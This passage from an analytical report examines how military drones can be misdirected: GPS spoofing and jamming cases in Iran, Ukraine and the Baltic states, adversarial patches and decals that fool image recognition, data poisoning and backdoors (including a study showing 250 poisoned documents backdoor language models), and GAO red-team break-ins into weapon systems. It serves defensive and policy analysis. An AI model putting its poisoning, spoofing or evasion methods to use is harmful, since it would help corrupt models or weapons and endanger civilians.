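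Many navigation computers weaken this check because they continually use the satellite position to correct the inertial estimate. If the false position moves slowly enough, the corrections shift the inertial estimate with it, and the two never differ by much. The defender can avoid this by keeping one inertial estimate uncorrected, purely for comparison.

Terrain matching gives the drone a position that depends on neither satellites nor accumulated sensor readings. If the drone with the cheap sensor got a good match every five minutes, the margin would never grow much beyond 460 metres. But matching works badly over open water, fresh snow and thick cloud, and a drone flying to a Baltic port in winter may encounter all three.

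### Three cases from before the war in Ukraine

In December 2009, The Wall Street Journal reported that militants in Iraq had recorded unencrypted live video from American Predator drones, using software that cost about $26. US troops had found the recordings on captured laptops. The militants could see what the Americans were watching, but there was no sign that they had interfered with the controls.

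Encryption keeps outsiders from reading a message, while authentication lets the receiver check who sent it. A drone can broadcast its video to anyone nearby and still reject every command that lacks the right code. People often call a drone hacked when outsiders can watch its video, which blurs the difference between the two.

Soldiers in Ukraine have done much the same as the militants. One of the 38 people Molloy interviewed in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)* described picking up the analogue video from an attack drone to see where it was heading. Digital links have since made this much harder.

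An attacker can take over a drone through its data link if the link is badly protected. Police forces can buy equipment that imitates the controller of some consumer drones and lands them. *Unfolding Challenges in Securing and Regulating Unmanned Air Vehicles* (Rout and Kumar, 2025), a survey of civilian drones, says the link typically runs a security protocol that provides confidentiality and authentication. How well the protocol works depends on how carefully the owner has set it up and guarded the keys.

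The most famous claim that an attacker took control of a drone involves the RQ-170, a secret American stealth drone that Iran displayed, almost undamaged, in December 2011. An Iranian engineer told The Christian Science Monitor that specialists had jammed its data link and then used false GPS signals to make it land in Iran as if it were reaching its home base in Afghanistan. American officials blamed a malfunction.

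Iran had the drone, but it has never published evidence of how it got it. The drone's good condition fits the engineer's story, though a malfunctioning aircraft can also glide down fairly gently. His story requires a secret military aircraft to have accepted forged signals, despite the encryption and inertial sensors one would expect on board. That is possible, but one anonymous engineer's word is weak evidence for it.

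The 2012 trial that Stop Killer Robots cites provides much better evidence. At White Sands in New Mexico, a University of Texas team led by Todd Humphreys sent false GPS signals to a small hovering helicopter drone from more than half a kilometre away. The signals made the drone's calculated height increase, so the autopilot brought it down, and a safety pilot had to take over before it hit the ground.

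The trial proved that false signals alone can move a drone that relies on civilian GPS. But the attack was about as easy as such attacks get, because the drone was hovering, the team knew exactly where it was, and its owners had agreed to the test. The team described its control of the drone as rudimentary.

### Russian drones in Belarus

Ukraine was diverting drones in large numbers by 2024. *Lost and spoofed* (Vakulina, 2024) reports that Ukraine listed 23 of 105 Russian drones as "lost" after an attack on 2 October, meaning they neither reached their targets nor were brought down by air defences. Two months later, Ukraine listed 50 of 110.

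Some of the missing drones turned up in Belarus. The Belarusian Hajun Project, a monitoring group, counted 9 drones crossing the border in July 2024, 49 in October and 151 in November. It suspected there were more crashes than it knew of, because the authorities were suppressing information. After one drone crashed in the town of Kalinkavichy, the authorities detained the homeowner whose camera had filmed it.

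John Hardie of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, told Vakulina that Ukraine was feeding the drones false positions and gradually steering them off course. He thought this could explain why they ended up in Belarus, since turning them back to Russia would take too sharp a change of course.

If he is right, Ukraine could influence the direction of some drones. But Russia launched more than 2,500 Shahed-type drones that November, and only 148 of them (under 6%) entered Belarus. The "lost" figures don't show much control either, because they include decoys and drones that simply crashed.

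Ukraine's Lima system now does this on a larger scale. Its maker told Melkozerova that it had jammed 20,500 Shahed drones in 18 months and misdirected dozens of missiles. A developer said the system could shift a weapon's calculated position by several kilometres, so that missiles came down in fields instead of on a city. In some past attacks, the false position was in Peru, which may well ruin an attack but is a poor way to steer a drone to a chosen target.

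These figures come from the manufacturer, and Ukraine has good reason to advertise the system. But Maksym Skoretskyy, who heads electronic warfare for Ukraine's land forces, admitted that jammed weapons still fall and hit something, and that an intact weapon does more damage than the debris of one destroyed in the air.

Trench Art's *Ukrainians Are Secretly Taking Control Of Russia's Shahed Drones* (2025) went further and claimed that spoofing was making some Shaheds land. That would be closer to what Iran claimed in 2011, but making a few drones land somewhere is still much easier than crashing one into a chosen building.

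### Ukrainian drones in NATO countries

In 2026 the same thing happened to Ukraine. Its long-range drones were attacking Russian oil ports on the Gulf of Finland, on routes that pass close to the Baltic states, and some of them came down in NATO countries.

A drone crashed in Lithuania on 23 March, and the prime minister confirmed the next day that it was Ukrainian, according to Meduza's *Ukrainian drones keep straying into Baltic and Finnish airspace* (2026). On 25 March, another drone hit the chimney of the Auvere power station in Estonia. ERR News' *EDF commander* reported that the second drone came from an attack on the Russian port of Ust-Luga, less than 50 kilometres away.

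Estonia's prosecutors were more cautious when they closed the case in October. Daily Baltic's *Probe finds no evidence of deliberate attack in Auvere drone incident* (2026) reports that the explosion had destroyed too much of the drone for them to establish its origin. They found no grounds to think that anyone had deliberately attacked Estonia.

Finland, which recovered four drones in March and April, reached the clearest official conclusion. Its police and Border Guard found that the drones came from Ukraine and that nobody had aimed them at Finland, according to Demokraatti's *Suomeen harhautuneissa drooneissa räjähteitä* (2026). They blamed strong interference with satellite navigation over the eastern Gulf of Finland, together with the weather. The drones carried explosives, but only one blew up when it fell.

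The most serious damage was in Latvia, where three drones crossed the border from Russia on 7 May and at least one hit an oil depot in Rēzekne, about 40 kilometres inside the country. The Latvian Ministry of Defence's *Unmanned aerial vehicles from russia enter Latvian airspace* (2026) lists four damaged tanks, all empty, and a fire that crews soon put out. *Ukrainian drone strike on empty Baltic fuel depot prompts top-level resignation* (Höller, 2026) reported no deaths or injuries from any of the stray Ukrainian drones up to that point, and attributed this mostly to luck. Latvia's defence minister resigned over the incident, and the prime minister resigned within days.

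The incursions continued on 19 May, when a Romanian F-16 on NATO patrol shot down a drone over Estonia. The next day, Lithuanian members of parliament had to take shelter as another drone approached Vilnius. At least four drones entered the Baltic states one night in November, again without reported injuries (Sytas and Golubkova, 2026, *Baltic nations, Finland issue overnight drone warnings as Russia, Ukraine exchange strikes*). Latvia and Estonia raised the alarm again on 27 November (Cole, 2026, *Two NATO states sound drone alert, scramble fighter jets*). Latvia could not say where that drone had come from.

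A Russian drone that had probably not been spoofed caused the worst injuries of this period on NATO soil. On 29 May a Geran-2 hit an apartment block in Galați, Romania, and injured a mother and her small child. Romania's president said Ukrainian air defences had probably struck the drone and knocked it off course (Aris, 2026, *Russian drone struck by Ukrainian air defences crashes into Romanian apartment block*). In *Press release No. 112* (2026), the Romanian Ministry of National Defence identified a Kometa receiver and a warhead of about 30 kilograms, but did not say why the drone had changed course.

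### Did Russia steer them?

Ukraine's foreign minister, Andrii Sybiha, said in March that Ukraine had intelligence that Russia was deliberately redirecting Ukrainian drones (The Kyiv Independent, *Russia redirected Ukrainian drones toward Finland, Baltic states, Ukraine says*, 2026). After the Rēzekne incident, he said investigations had "proved" it (Ukrinform, *Drone incidents in Latvia caused by Russian EW, Ukraine’s FM Sybiha says*). But later that month a Ukrainian military source told Reuters that investigators were still trying to determine how Russia was doing it (*Analysis-Errant Ukrainian drones fuel tensions on NATO's eastern flank*, 2026). It is hard to see how Ukraine could have proved that the diversions were deliberate without knowing how they worked.

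Lithuania's foreign minister also called the diversions deliberate, in The Independent's *How Ukraine and Russia’s drone war spread into Europe* (2026), but an adviser to the country's president told Reuters only that this was possible. Russia denies steering the drones. Its defence ministry accused Ukraine of attacking through Latvian airspace, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Military Accuses Ukraine of Launching Drone Attacks From Latvian Airspace* (2026). Latvia and Ukraine deny the accusation, and Meduza found no independent confirmation.

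A senior Swedish military source gave Reuters another explanation. He said Ukraine was deliberately flying its drones close to the Baltic border because Russia would be reluctant to fire towards NATO territory. Ukraine denied this too. If he was right, even a small navigation error could take a drone across the border.

*Baltic Drone incidents and Russian Narratives*, from the German political foundation Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, calls claims of systematic takeover "likely exaggerated" and describes navigation errors caused by interference as more plausible in most cases. It points out that Ukraine has sent hundreds of drones towards north-western Russia and only a relatively small number have strayed.

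People are also more likely to hear about drones that drift west, because these come down in NATO countries, where governments investigate and newspapers report them, while a drone that drifts east probably falls in a Russian forest. Random errors could therefore look like a campaign against the Baltic states. The count in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *At least 24 drone incidents recorded in Baltic states* (2026), which starts in January 2025, can't distinguish the two, because it covers only one side of the border and includes some Russian drones.

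The spoofing transmitters identified in Kaliningrad are too far away to have affected the drones near the Gulf of Finland. C4ISRNET reports that Lithuania had counted 36 of them, up from three at the start of 2025, with a reach of 450 kilometres. Researchers have also traced Baltic interference to two coastal sites there. Ust-Luga is roughly 700 kilometres from Kaliningrad. The Earth's curvature also limits range at low altitude, so a ground transmitter can reach an airliner about 400 kilometres away, but a drone flying at 300 metres only within about 70 kilometres. Something closer must have affected the drones, which fits the Finnish findings.

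How far a drone strayed doesn't show whether it was jammed or spoofed either. At 2 kilometres of drift per 100 flown, a jammed drone would have to fly 2,000 kilometres to end up 40 kilometres off course. With the cheap sensor from the table, it would drift that far in about 48 minutes. Jamming alone could therefore explain Rēzekne if the drone had poor sensors, and spoofing could explain it whether the sensors were good or poor.

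The choice of an oil depot is harder to attribute to chance. Modris Kairišs, who heads the Latvian military's centre for unmanned systems, suggested that the drones' own software was responsible, though nobody has confirmed this. In European Pravda's *Latvia suggests AI component may have caused stray Ukrainian drones to hit* (2026), he says that long-range drones can search for the targets they were programmed to find, and that the Latvian oil tanks resemble those in Russia.

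Part of his evidence is that two drones hit the same point, but accounts of the crashes conflict. Just Security's *Ukrainian Drone Incursions into Baltic States, Russian Electronic Warfare Countermeasures* says the second drone crashed in a field. The day after the strike, the defence ministry was still looking for a second crash site. Kyiv Post's *Latvia Suggests AI May Have Redirected Ukrainian Drones* puts both crashes near the depot, but on different days.

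If Kairišs is right, Russian interference put the drone in the wrong country, and its recognition software then found something that looked like its target, so nobody chose that depot. This would be worrying, because the drone could accurately hit the wrong thing without the attacker having precise control of it.

Russian interference very probably caused most of these incidents. Russia may also have pushed some drones towards NATO countries on purpose, but the public evidence doesn't show that it did, and there is even less reason to think it chose individual targets. Whether Russia meant to divert the drones also affects its legal responsibility.

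### Hackers who got in but couldn't steer

Hackers have also broken into computer systems used with drones without gaining control of any drone in flight. Militarnyi's *InformNapalm* describes how the Ukrainian group Fenix, working with the volunteer intelligence community InformNapalm, got into the accounts of dozens of Russian military personnel. For more than six months, the hackers could watch the monitoring systems that Russian drone operators used.

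They passed what they saw to Ukrainian forces, who used it to shoot down drones and attack launch sites. They say they did not control the drones. This is all the hackers' own account, but that claim is fairly believable because they had little reason to play down their success. Staying undetected may also have been more useful to them, since interfering with a single flight could have given them away.

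An attack on a Russian software supplier came closer to affecting a whole fleet. The supplier makes "1001", custom firmware that adapts Chinese consumer drones for military use, and says that about 200,000 drones have received it. According to The Record's *Cyberattack deals blow to Russian firmware used to repurpose civilian drones*, unknown hackers broke into the servers that distribute the firmware, put false messages on the terminals that install it, and then disabled the system.

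The developers said that the hackers had not altered the firmware and that the risk of malicious code was "extremely low". They had an incentive to reassure soldiers, and they did advise operators to disconnect their terminals. Still, the known effect of the hack was to stop updates. To redirect drones, the hackers would have had to write altered firmware that still flew properly, get it past any checks and keep it hidden until the drones were in use.

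Companies can stop drones without hacking anything. On 1 February 2026 SpaceX blocked Russian users in Ukraine from Starlink, its satellite internet service, which cut the drones' connection without giving anyone control of them. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russia's Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* found that the block was already reducing Russia's ability to hit Ukrainian supply lines at longer ranges.

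### What removing the link does and doesn't close

Deptula and the drone makers are right that a drone with no command receiver can't obey a forged command in flight, but few of the diversions described above needed a command link.

| Way in | Does removing the data link close it? |
|---|---|
| Intercepting the video | Yes, because the drone no longer sends any |
| Forging commands in flight | Yes |
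| Jamming the link | Yes, because there is nothing to jam |
| Spoofing satellite navigation | No, unless the designer also removes the satellite receiver |
| Deceiving the camera | No, and no operator can check the picture |
| Altering the mission file | No, because this happens before launch |
| Tampering with an update | No, for the same reason |

Removing the satellite receiver as well would stop an attacker from misdirecting the weapon with fake satellite signals. C4ISRNET reports that Ukraine is building drones that can fly without satellites, including one called the Sichen. A drone without a receiver depends entirely on its inertial sensors, its camera and preloaded maps. If the maps are wrong or clouds hide the ground, it has little else with which to correct navigation errors.

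The owner also loses the ability to call the drone back. Latvian radar detected the drones entering the country, and a drone flying at 180 kilometres an hour takes about 13 minutes to cover the 40 kilometres from the Russian border to Rēzekne. In principle, Latvia could have warned Ukraine in time for an operator to abort the attack, but the warning would have had to be very quick and the operator would have needed a working link to the drones.

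A link to the drone doesn't help if the operator sees nothing wrong. A spoofed drone transmits the false position, so the operator's map shows it on the planned route. To notice the problem, the operator needs a live picture of the ground or a warning from someone else's radar. Long-range drones often can't send live video, and even with video, an operator watching a dozen drones may not be able to tell one stretch of forest from another.

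Optical cable avoids much of this trade-off at short range, because the operator can still see the drone's video and abort the attack without using radio. But C4ISRNET reports that the soaring cost of the cable limits how far cable-guided drones can go, so it doesn't help with attacks hundreds of kilometres away.

Whether removing the radio link makes a drone safer therefore depends on how an enemy is most likely to interfere with the drone. Removing the link could eliminate the main danger for a short-range drone whose link is poorly protected, but it would not have addressed the most likely reason that the long-range drones strayed into the Baltic states.

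### What would settle it

Flight logs would be the best evidence. If a drone's computer recorded its satellite position, inertial estimate and camera matches separately, investigators could see which went wrong. A satellite position that vanished before the drone began to drift would point to jamming. If the satellite position stayed steady while the other two moved away from it, spoofing would be the obvious explanation. Finland's three unexploded drones may hold better records than the wreck at Auvere, if their memory survived.

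A Ukrainian defence adviser cited by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung warns that Russia repairs or copies downed Ukrainian drones and might use them for provocations in Europe. Identifying a drone's model from its wreckage would then not prove who launched it, so investigators would also need Ukraine's launch records and radar tracks.

Investigators would need recordings of the false signals, matched to the drone's flight, to show that a diversion was deliberate. An operator who adjusts the signals as a particular drone moves is trying to steer it, while one who sends the same false position to everything within range is probably just protecting a port.

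Ukraine could also publish the planned routes and last known positions of all its missing drones, including those that probably fell in Russia. If the drones scattered in every direction, interference would be enough to explain where they went. If drones on different routes kept ending up at the same few places, far from their targets, it would be much harder to argue that nobody was steering them.

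## Can false images or tampered training data make a weapon choose the wrong target?

Researchers have made recognition software miss vehicles in plain view, and have made ordinary cars read posters as road signs. Making an attack drone mistake a school bus for a military truck is a different and probably harder task, and none of the experiments described here did this. Tampered training data could in principle cause the same mistake across a whole fleet, but the best recent measurements come from language models, which work on text, while drones need models that work on images. Neither false images nor tampered training data requires a data link to the drone.

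### From pixels to a label

A camera frame reaches the recognition model as a grid of numbers, which record the brightness of each colour at each pixel. The network passes these numbers through many layers, and each layer multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results. Training sets the weights. Early layers tend to respond to edges and patches of colour, and later ones to larger features such as wheels. For each box and each class, the last layer produces a number *z*, which the software typically turns into a confidence score:

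score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

A *z* of −2 gives a score of 0.12, and a *z* of 2 gives 0.88. With a threshold of 0.5, the drone would ignore the first object and treat the second as a candidate target. The score measures how strongly the image resembles what the network learned, though people often read it as the probability that the label is right. A model can give a very high score to something unlike anything in its training data.

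An adversarial example is an input altered to make a model misread it. Suppose *z* depends on 10,000 pixel values, and a barely visible change to any one of them moves *z* by 0.0004. Random changes to all of them would mostly cancel out, typically moving *z* by only about 0.04. But if an attacker picks the direction of every change, the changes add up to 4, enough to take the score from 0.12 to 0.88. Real networks are more complicated than a single sum, but for small changes they often behave enough like one for this attack to work.

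An attacker on a battlefield usually can't edit the pixels inside a drone's computer, so has to change the scene. The camera blurs fine detail, so physical attacks mostly use bold patterns that a person can see but wouldn't mistake for the object the model reports. In 2017, *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* described 3D-printed objects that, from many angles, made a standard image classifier give a wrong label chosen by the attacker. The best known is a turtle that the classifier usually labelled a rifle, as the review *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) recounts.

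### Hiding a target, faking one and mislabelling a bus

An attacker might want to hide a real target, create a false one, or make a protected object such as an ambulance look like a target. Most research on vehicles seen from above concerns hiding real targets and provides little evidence about the danger to protected objects.

To hide a tank, an attacker only has to push its score below the threshold, and any error that does this is enough, including a wrong but harmless label. Turning an ambulance into a target is harder, because the attacker has to push one particular score above the threshold while the picture still contains plenty of evidence that the vehicle is an ambulance. *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (2025) found a similar difference with road signs, where forcing a chosen wrong label was harder than causing an error of any kind.

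An attack's success also depends on which label the attacker wants the model to give. In *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025), which altered digital images, attacks aiming for "bicycle" succeeded 94% of the time on average across seven models, but those aiming for "road" succeeded only 41% of the time. These figures don't show how often attacks aiming for "armoured vehicle" would succeed. *Breaking Barriers in Physical-World Adversarial Examples* (2024) found that existing patches designed to force a chosen label did poorly on most models their designers had no access to.

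Someone creating a false target has more freedom, because they can build the object from scratch. A plywood tank doesn't need a specially designed pattern if it looks enough like a tank. Armies build decoys to make the enemy waste weapons, which may well spare lives. But the warhead explodes at the decoy, so a decoy beside an apartment block endangers the people inside the building even if the drone never mistakes the building for a target.

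A drone may also mistake an unaltered civilian object for a target, as may have happened with the oil tanks in Latvia.

### Hiding vehicles from above

In the most careful of the recent experiments, *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) designed a printable decal for a vehicle's roof and tested it in simulated aerial images. Most of the tests were against segmentation models, which label every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. On one such model, the decal hid 69% of vehicles when the camera was almost directly overhead at 19 to 30 metres, but only 4% at 50 to 63 metres. Success also fell as the camera moved away from the vertical, and reached zero beyond 60 degrees.

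The drop with height is largely due to resolution. In the main setting, each pixel covers 5.6 centimetres of ground, so a 2-metre decal is about 36 pixels across. At twice the height it would be about 18 pixels across, and much of the pattern would blur away. An attack drone would probably have to choose its target from well beyond 60 metres.

Shrestha and colleagues also compared the decal with a plain grey square of the same size to see how much of the effect came from the pattern. Averaged over all heights and angles, the decal hid about 13% of vehicles from that model, and the grey square hid 8%. A separate pattern designed for each image worked every time, but a decal that had to work on any vehicle succeeded in only 42% of the same images. Pictures of failed recognition can therefore be misleading if the researchers tailored the pattern to that photograph.

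The decal barely affected the four object detectors in the study, which are closer to what the V2U carries. The researchers also printed it, put it on toy cars and took 21 photographs that reproduced the view from 20 to 50 metres up. The decal failed in all of them. Its true success rate could still be as high as 13%, since at that rate there would be about a 5% chance of 21 failures in 21 attempts. The researchers warn against applying this limit to full-size vehicles outdoors.

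Covering the whole vehicle seems to work much better. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) tested a 1:18 model car wrapped in patterned film, counting a success whenever a detector's confidence fell below 50%. The success rate was 66% to 73%, about ten percentage points lower than in simulation, and it held up against detectors that weren't used to design the pattern. The simulated views were from 5 to 40 metres away, so the result is weak evidence about a drone searching from high up. *Physical Adversarial Camouflage through Gradient Calibration and Regularization* (2025) found in simulation that such camouflage works better from above than from ground level, where the tyres still reveal the car.

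Tests on full-size cars fall between these results. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, compare patterns on a car's roof with patterns on the ground around it. In digital images, the ground patterns worked better, cutting the detector's confidence by 86%. In the physical results, which Woo and Lee credit to a 2022 study, the roof patterns generally worked better. Cars with patterned roofs kept 20% to 34% of their usual confidence score when viewed from about 40 metres up, and 21% to 75% from 60 metres. If a car normally scores 0.9 and the detection threshold is 0.5, a drop to 30% of its usual score (0.27) would probably hide it, but a drop to 75% (0.68) would not.

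Printing alone can remove most of an attack's effect. In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025), digital patches cut one detector's average confidence from 0.96 to 0.55, but printed copies cut it only to 0.88. *STROKE* (2026), a preliminary test on image classifiers, reports that its attack succeeded 99% of the time on digital images and 46% of the time on phone photos of those images.

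### False signs fool real cars

Creating false objects has worked better on commercial products. In *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025) printed 60-centimetre posters that software read as road signs, although only 21% of the people they surveyed saw a real sign in them. Outdoors, the software misread the posters in 83% of video frames at distances of up to 30 metres. The posters also fooled two production cars in 97% of drives past them.

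Results varied with the detector, the distance and the light. The researchers designed the posters against YOLOv5, which belongs to the same family as the V2U's detector. In daylight, a false stop sign fooled an older detector, YOLOv4, in every frame within 10 metres but in only 17% of frames at 25 to 30 metres. At night, the false stop sign's success rate against YOLOv5 fell to 48%.

Attempts to hide real signs from commercial cars have been much less successful. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested published hiding methods on four popular car models. Of 30 combinations of car, sign and method, 28 failed completely and two worked every time. The overall success rate was 7%, compared with an average of 52% in the original papers.

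Wang and colleagues attributed part of the gap to these cars' software, which keeps a detected sign in memory until the car has passed it. An attack that hides a sign therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while a false sign has to work only once. If an attack has a 50% chance of working in each of ten frames, and the frames are independent, the chance of hiding a sign throughout is 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%. The chance that a false sign registers at least once is about 99.9%.

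If a drone selects the first object that scores above its confidence threshold, a false target has to pass that threshold only once. Requiring the same label in nearly every frame would make the deception much less likely to work, but the drone would also miss more real targets.

Results with flat posters beside a road are far from showing that a bus can be made to look like a rocket launcher from the air. The closest evidence about commercial drones concerns the tracking software that follows an object after someone has selected it. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) made a drone switch from the object it was following to another of the same kind, but they did this by disturbing the camera mount, not by using a false image.

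Hiding objects from image-recognition systems is well established at short range, and false road signs have fooled real cars. The evidence that an attacker could make a protected vehicle look like a target comes mostly from close-up objects and digital images. The possibility should be taken seriously, but this evidence is not enough to estimate how often such an attack would work from the air.

### Tampering with the training data

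Data poisoning means tampering with training data so that the trained model misbehaves. An attacker can use it to plant a backdoor, which is hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. For example, a drone's model might label everything normally until a particular marking on a roof comes into view.

Ordinary testing is bad at finding backdoors. If the trigger appears in one in a million images, a test with 10,000 images has only about a 1% chance of including it. The owner copies the model to every drone in the fleet, so one backdoor can make them all fail in the same way, and the attacker doesn't need to go near any of them.

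An attacker has several opportunities to tamper with a recognition model because many people handle it. A developer may start from a public network that someone else trained, add pictures of military vehicles, hire people to label them, retrain the network and send out the result as an update. Shrestha, Ababneh and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Unmanned Aerial Systems' Risks and Mitigation Strategies*, list tampering during production, distribution and updates among the threats to drones. They warn that compromised components may be hard to detect once a drone is on a mission.

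Anyone can put poisoned material on the public web and hope that a developer collects it, but *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) points out that poisoning the later stages of training requires access to the developer's own training process. Russia's Mushtra-E system accepts only images from the user's own aircraft, which excludes pictures planted on the web. But an enemy can still influence what those aircraft see, and a careless labeller could label a convincing decoy as a real tank.

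Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) made the best measurement of how little tampering is enough to corrupt a model, in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained 72 language models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters (the adjustable weights). Each model's training text included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents meant to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. This backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 documents, but 100 were not enough.

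For the largest model, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Researchers had previously assumed that an attacker needed to control a fixed percentage of the data, which would make large models very hard to poison. *The 'Sure' Trap* (2025) summarises previous results in which poisoning 0.01% to 0.1% of the initial training data, or a few dozen examples at later stages, was enough.

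The figure of 250 doesn't apply directly to drones. Souly and colleagues tested only language models, and gibberish is a much cruder result than a specific false label. A military image set might hold only a few thousand pictures, in which case 250 bad ones would be a sizeable share, and a person could check every picture. The backdoors also weakened in some experiments when training continued on clean data. But the general finding that a large amount of good data doesn't necessarily cancel out the effect of a small amount of bad data probably does matter for drones.

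An attacker using a backdoor also has to get the trigger into view. To make a drone attack a particular bus, someone would have to put the marking on that bus. Tampering that made the model misread civilian vehicles in general would not require a marking, but ordinary tests should detect it, provided the owner repeats them after every update.

### Why a few extra false alarms matter

Civilian vehicles usually far outnumber military ones, so even a small error rate can produce many wrong targets. For example, a model might correctly flag 90% of military vehicles and wrongly flag 1% of civilian ones. In a search area with 10 military vehicles and 1,000 civilian ones, it would flag 9 military vehicles and 10 civilian ones, so more than half of its targets would be civilian.

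civilian share of targets = civilian flagged / (civilian flagged + military flagged)

If an attack raises the false-alarm rate to 5%, the model flags 50 civilian vehicles and the same 9 military ones, so the civilian share of flagged vehicles rises from 53% to 85%. The last column of the table assumes that the army sends ten drones and that each attacks a different flagged vehicle, chosen at random.

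| Situation | Military flagged | Civilian flagged | Civilian share | Civilian vehicles hit by ten drones |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 9 | 10 | 53% | 5.3 |
| False-alarm rate rises to 5% | 9 | 50 | 85% | 8.5 |
| Enemy hides half the military vehicles it would have flagged | 4.5 | 10 | 69% | 6.9 |

In this case, where the army has only ten drones, five times as many false alarms lead to about 60% more wrongful attacks. The number of wrongful attacks would rise fivefold only if the army had enough weapons to attack everything the model flagged.

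The third row shows that hiding military vehicles can also endanger civilians. The enemy does nothing to civilian vehicles, but the drones keep searching, and a larger share of what they find is civilian. The evidence is strongest for hiding, so this may be the more realistic danger. The danger disappears if a drone that finds no good target gives up instead of settling for a doubtful one.

Raising the rate from 1% to 5% would add 40 false alarms. An attacker using printed patterns would have to put them on at least 40 civilian vehicles, and on more if the patterns sometimes failed. The same increase could also come from a poisoned model, without anyone touching a vehicle, or from unfamiliar weather, without any attack.

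### What the defences can and can't do

A second type of sensor helps if the same trick doesn't fool both. A printed pattern changes how a bus looks to an ordinary camera but has little effect on its shape or heat. If the drone attacks only when two sensors both detect a military vehicle, each with a 5% false-alarm rate and a 90% detection rate, and their errors are independent, it flags 2.5 civilian vehicles and 8.1 military ones. The civilian share of flagged vehicles falls from 85% to 24%. Most of that benefit disappears if one object fools both sensors. *Revisiting Physically Realizable Adversarial Object Attack against LiDAR-based Detection* (2025) shows that specially shaped objects can also fool detectors that use lidar, which measures shape with a laser. Extra sensors also add cost and weight, which is a problem for a drone that sells for a few hundred dollars.

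Geographic limits work more simply, by excluding most civilian vehicles. If the permitted area contained all 10 military vehicles but only 100 civilian ones, the model would flag 5 civilian vehicles at the 5% rate, and 36% of the flagged vehicles would be civilian. These limits can work even if the attack goes unnoticed. But they depend on the drone's navigation, which an enemy may have spoofed, and they require an area with few civilians.

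Developers can also train the model on altered images with the correct labels, a method called adversarial training. *A Survey of Security Challenges and Solutions for UAS Traffic Management* (2026) reports that this makes models more robust to real-world variation, but gives no overall figure for the gain. Developers can include only known kinds of attack, so a new kind may still work.

Another defence looks for suspicious patches and removes them before the model processes the image. According to the same survey, this cuts attack success by about 30%, but the best patches succeed more than 80% of the time, so about half of those attacks would still get through. The survey also reports that software for monitoring a model's confidence in flight isn't ready for use, and that small drones have no standard set of physical attack tests. Without standard tests, it is hard to compare defences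 or to know whether a manufacturer tested its own against difficult attacks.

### What a convincing test would look like

The missing experiment would use full-size civilian vehicles outdoors and an unarmed drone running the software of a real weapon. Independent testers without access to the drone's recognition model would put a pattern on a bus or an ambulance, designed to make the drone select it as a target. They would test the pattern from the distance at which the drone normally chooses targets to the point of impact. Other vehicles would carry a random pattern of the same size, to show whether the design mattered or the drone was reacting to an unfamiliar object.

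It takes many trials to show that a drone rarely makes mistakes. If it makes none in *n* independent approaches, its true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% would take about 300 approaches without a mistake, and the vehicle example shows that even 1% can be far too high. Showing that it is below 0.1% would take about 3,000. The 21 photographs of toy cars are far too few to establish either rate.

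Poisoning needs a separate test. One team would secretly tamper with the training data of some recognition models and leave others clean. The weapon's developers would then try to find the tampered models with their normal checks. If they missed most of them, passing an acceptance test would be weak evidence that a drone's model had no backdoor. The same test could vary the number of poisoned images to see whether anything like the 250-document result holds for the detectors that drones use.

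## How easily weapons have been broken into under test

American testers have repeatedly broken into major weapon systems, sometimes within hours and often with simple methods. But no public report describes them making a weapon attack the wrong target. Most of the systems they tested were not autonomous weapons, so the results are better evidence about military computers in general than about drones that choose their own targets.

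These testers, called red teams, play the attacker with the owner's permission. The United States publishes more about their work than any other country, but it keeps the names of the weapons and the details of the flaws secret.

### An hour to get in, a day to take control

The most detailed public account is still *Weapon Systems Cybersecurity* (2018) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. GAO staff read test reports from 2012 to 2017 on weapons still under development and interviewed officials from nine weapons programmes. Nearly every major programme that went through operational testing in those years had flaws serious enough to threaten its mission.

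In one test, a two-person team got into a weapon system in an hour and had full control of it within a day. Another team took over the operators' terminals, which let it watch their screens in real time and manipulate the system. A third made a message pop up telling users to insert two quarters to continue. Several teams could copy, change or delete data, and changing the data could be enough to redirect a weapon.

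Much of this hacking took little skill. One team guessed an administrator's password in nine seconds, and others found passwords online because nobody had changed the manufacturer's defaults. A test official told GAO that the time it takes to guess a password is a poor measure of security. A determined enemy can spend months or years on a target, so it hardly matters whether guessing the password takes hours or days.

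Some programme offices already knew about the flaws. One office had fixed only 1 of the 20 problems found in an earlier assessment, and testers used those same problems to take control of the system. Officials said they had worked out a solution, but that a contractor's error had kept it from being installed.

Some systems did better. One kept out remote attackers, but not insiders or "near-siders". Near-siders are people who have no right to use a system but can physically reach it, such as visitors touring a warship. Cheap drones give an enemy plenty of physical access, because they crash on enemy territory and researchers take them apart. A captured drone gives an attacker time to look for a flaw that all the drones share, though it doesn't let the attacker command the others.

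The defenders often didn't notice the intrusion. One test team worked inside a system for several weeks undetected, and another went unnoticed even though it was deliberately "noisy". In a third test the intrusion alarm worked, but it was always red, so the operators had come to ignore it. When testers rebooted a system to imitate an attack, the operators didn't suspect one because unexplained crashes were normal.

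Knowing about the attack didn't always help either. In one test, operators spotted the testers and tried to block them, but the testers easily got round the block. In another, the operators needed outside help to get the system working again.

### Were the tests realistic?

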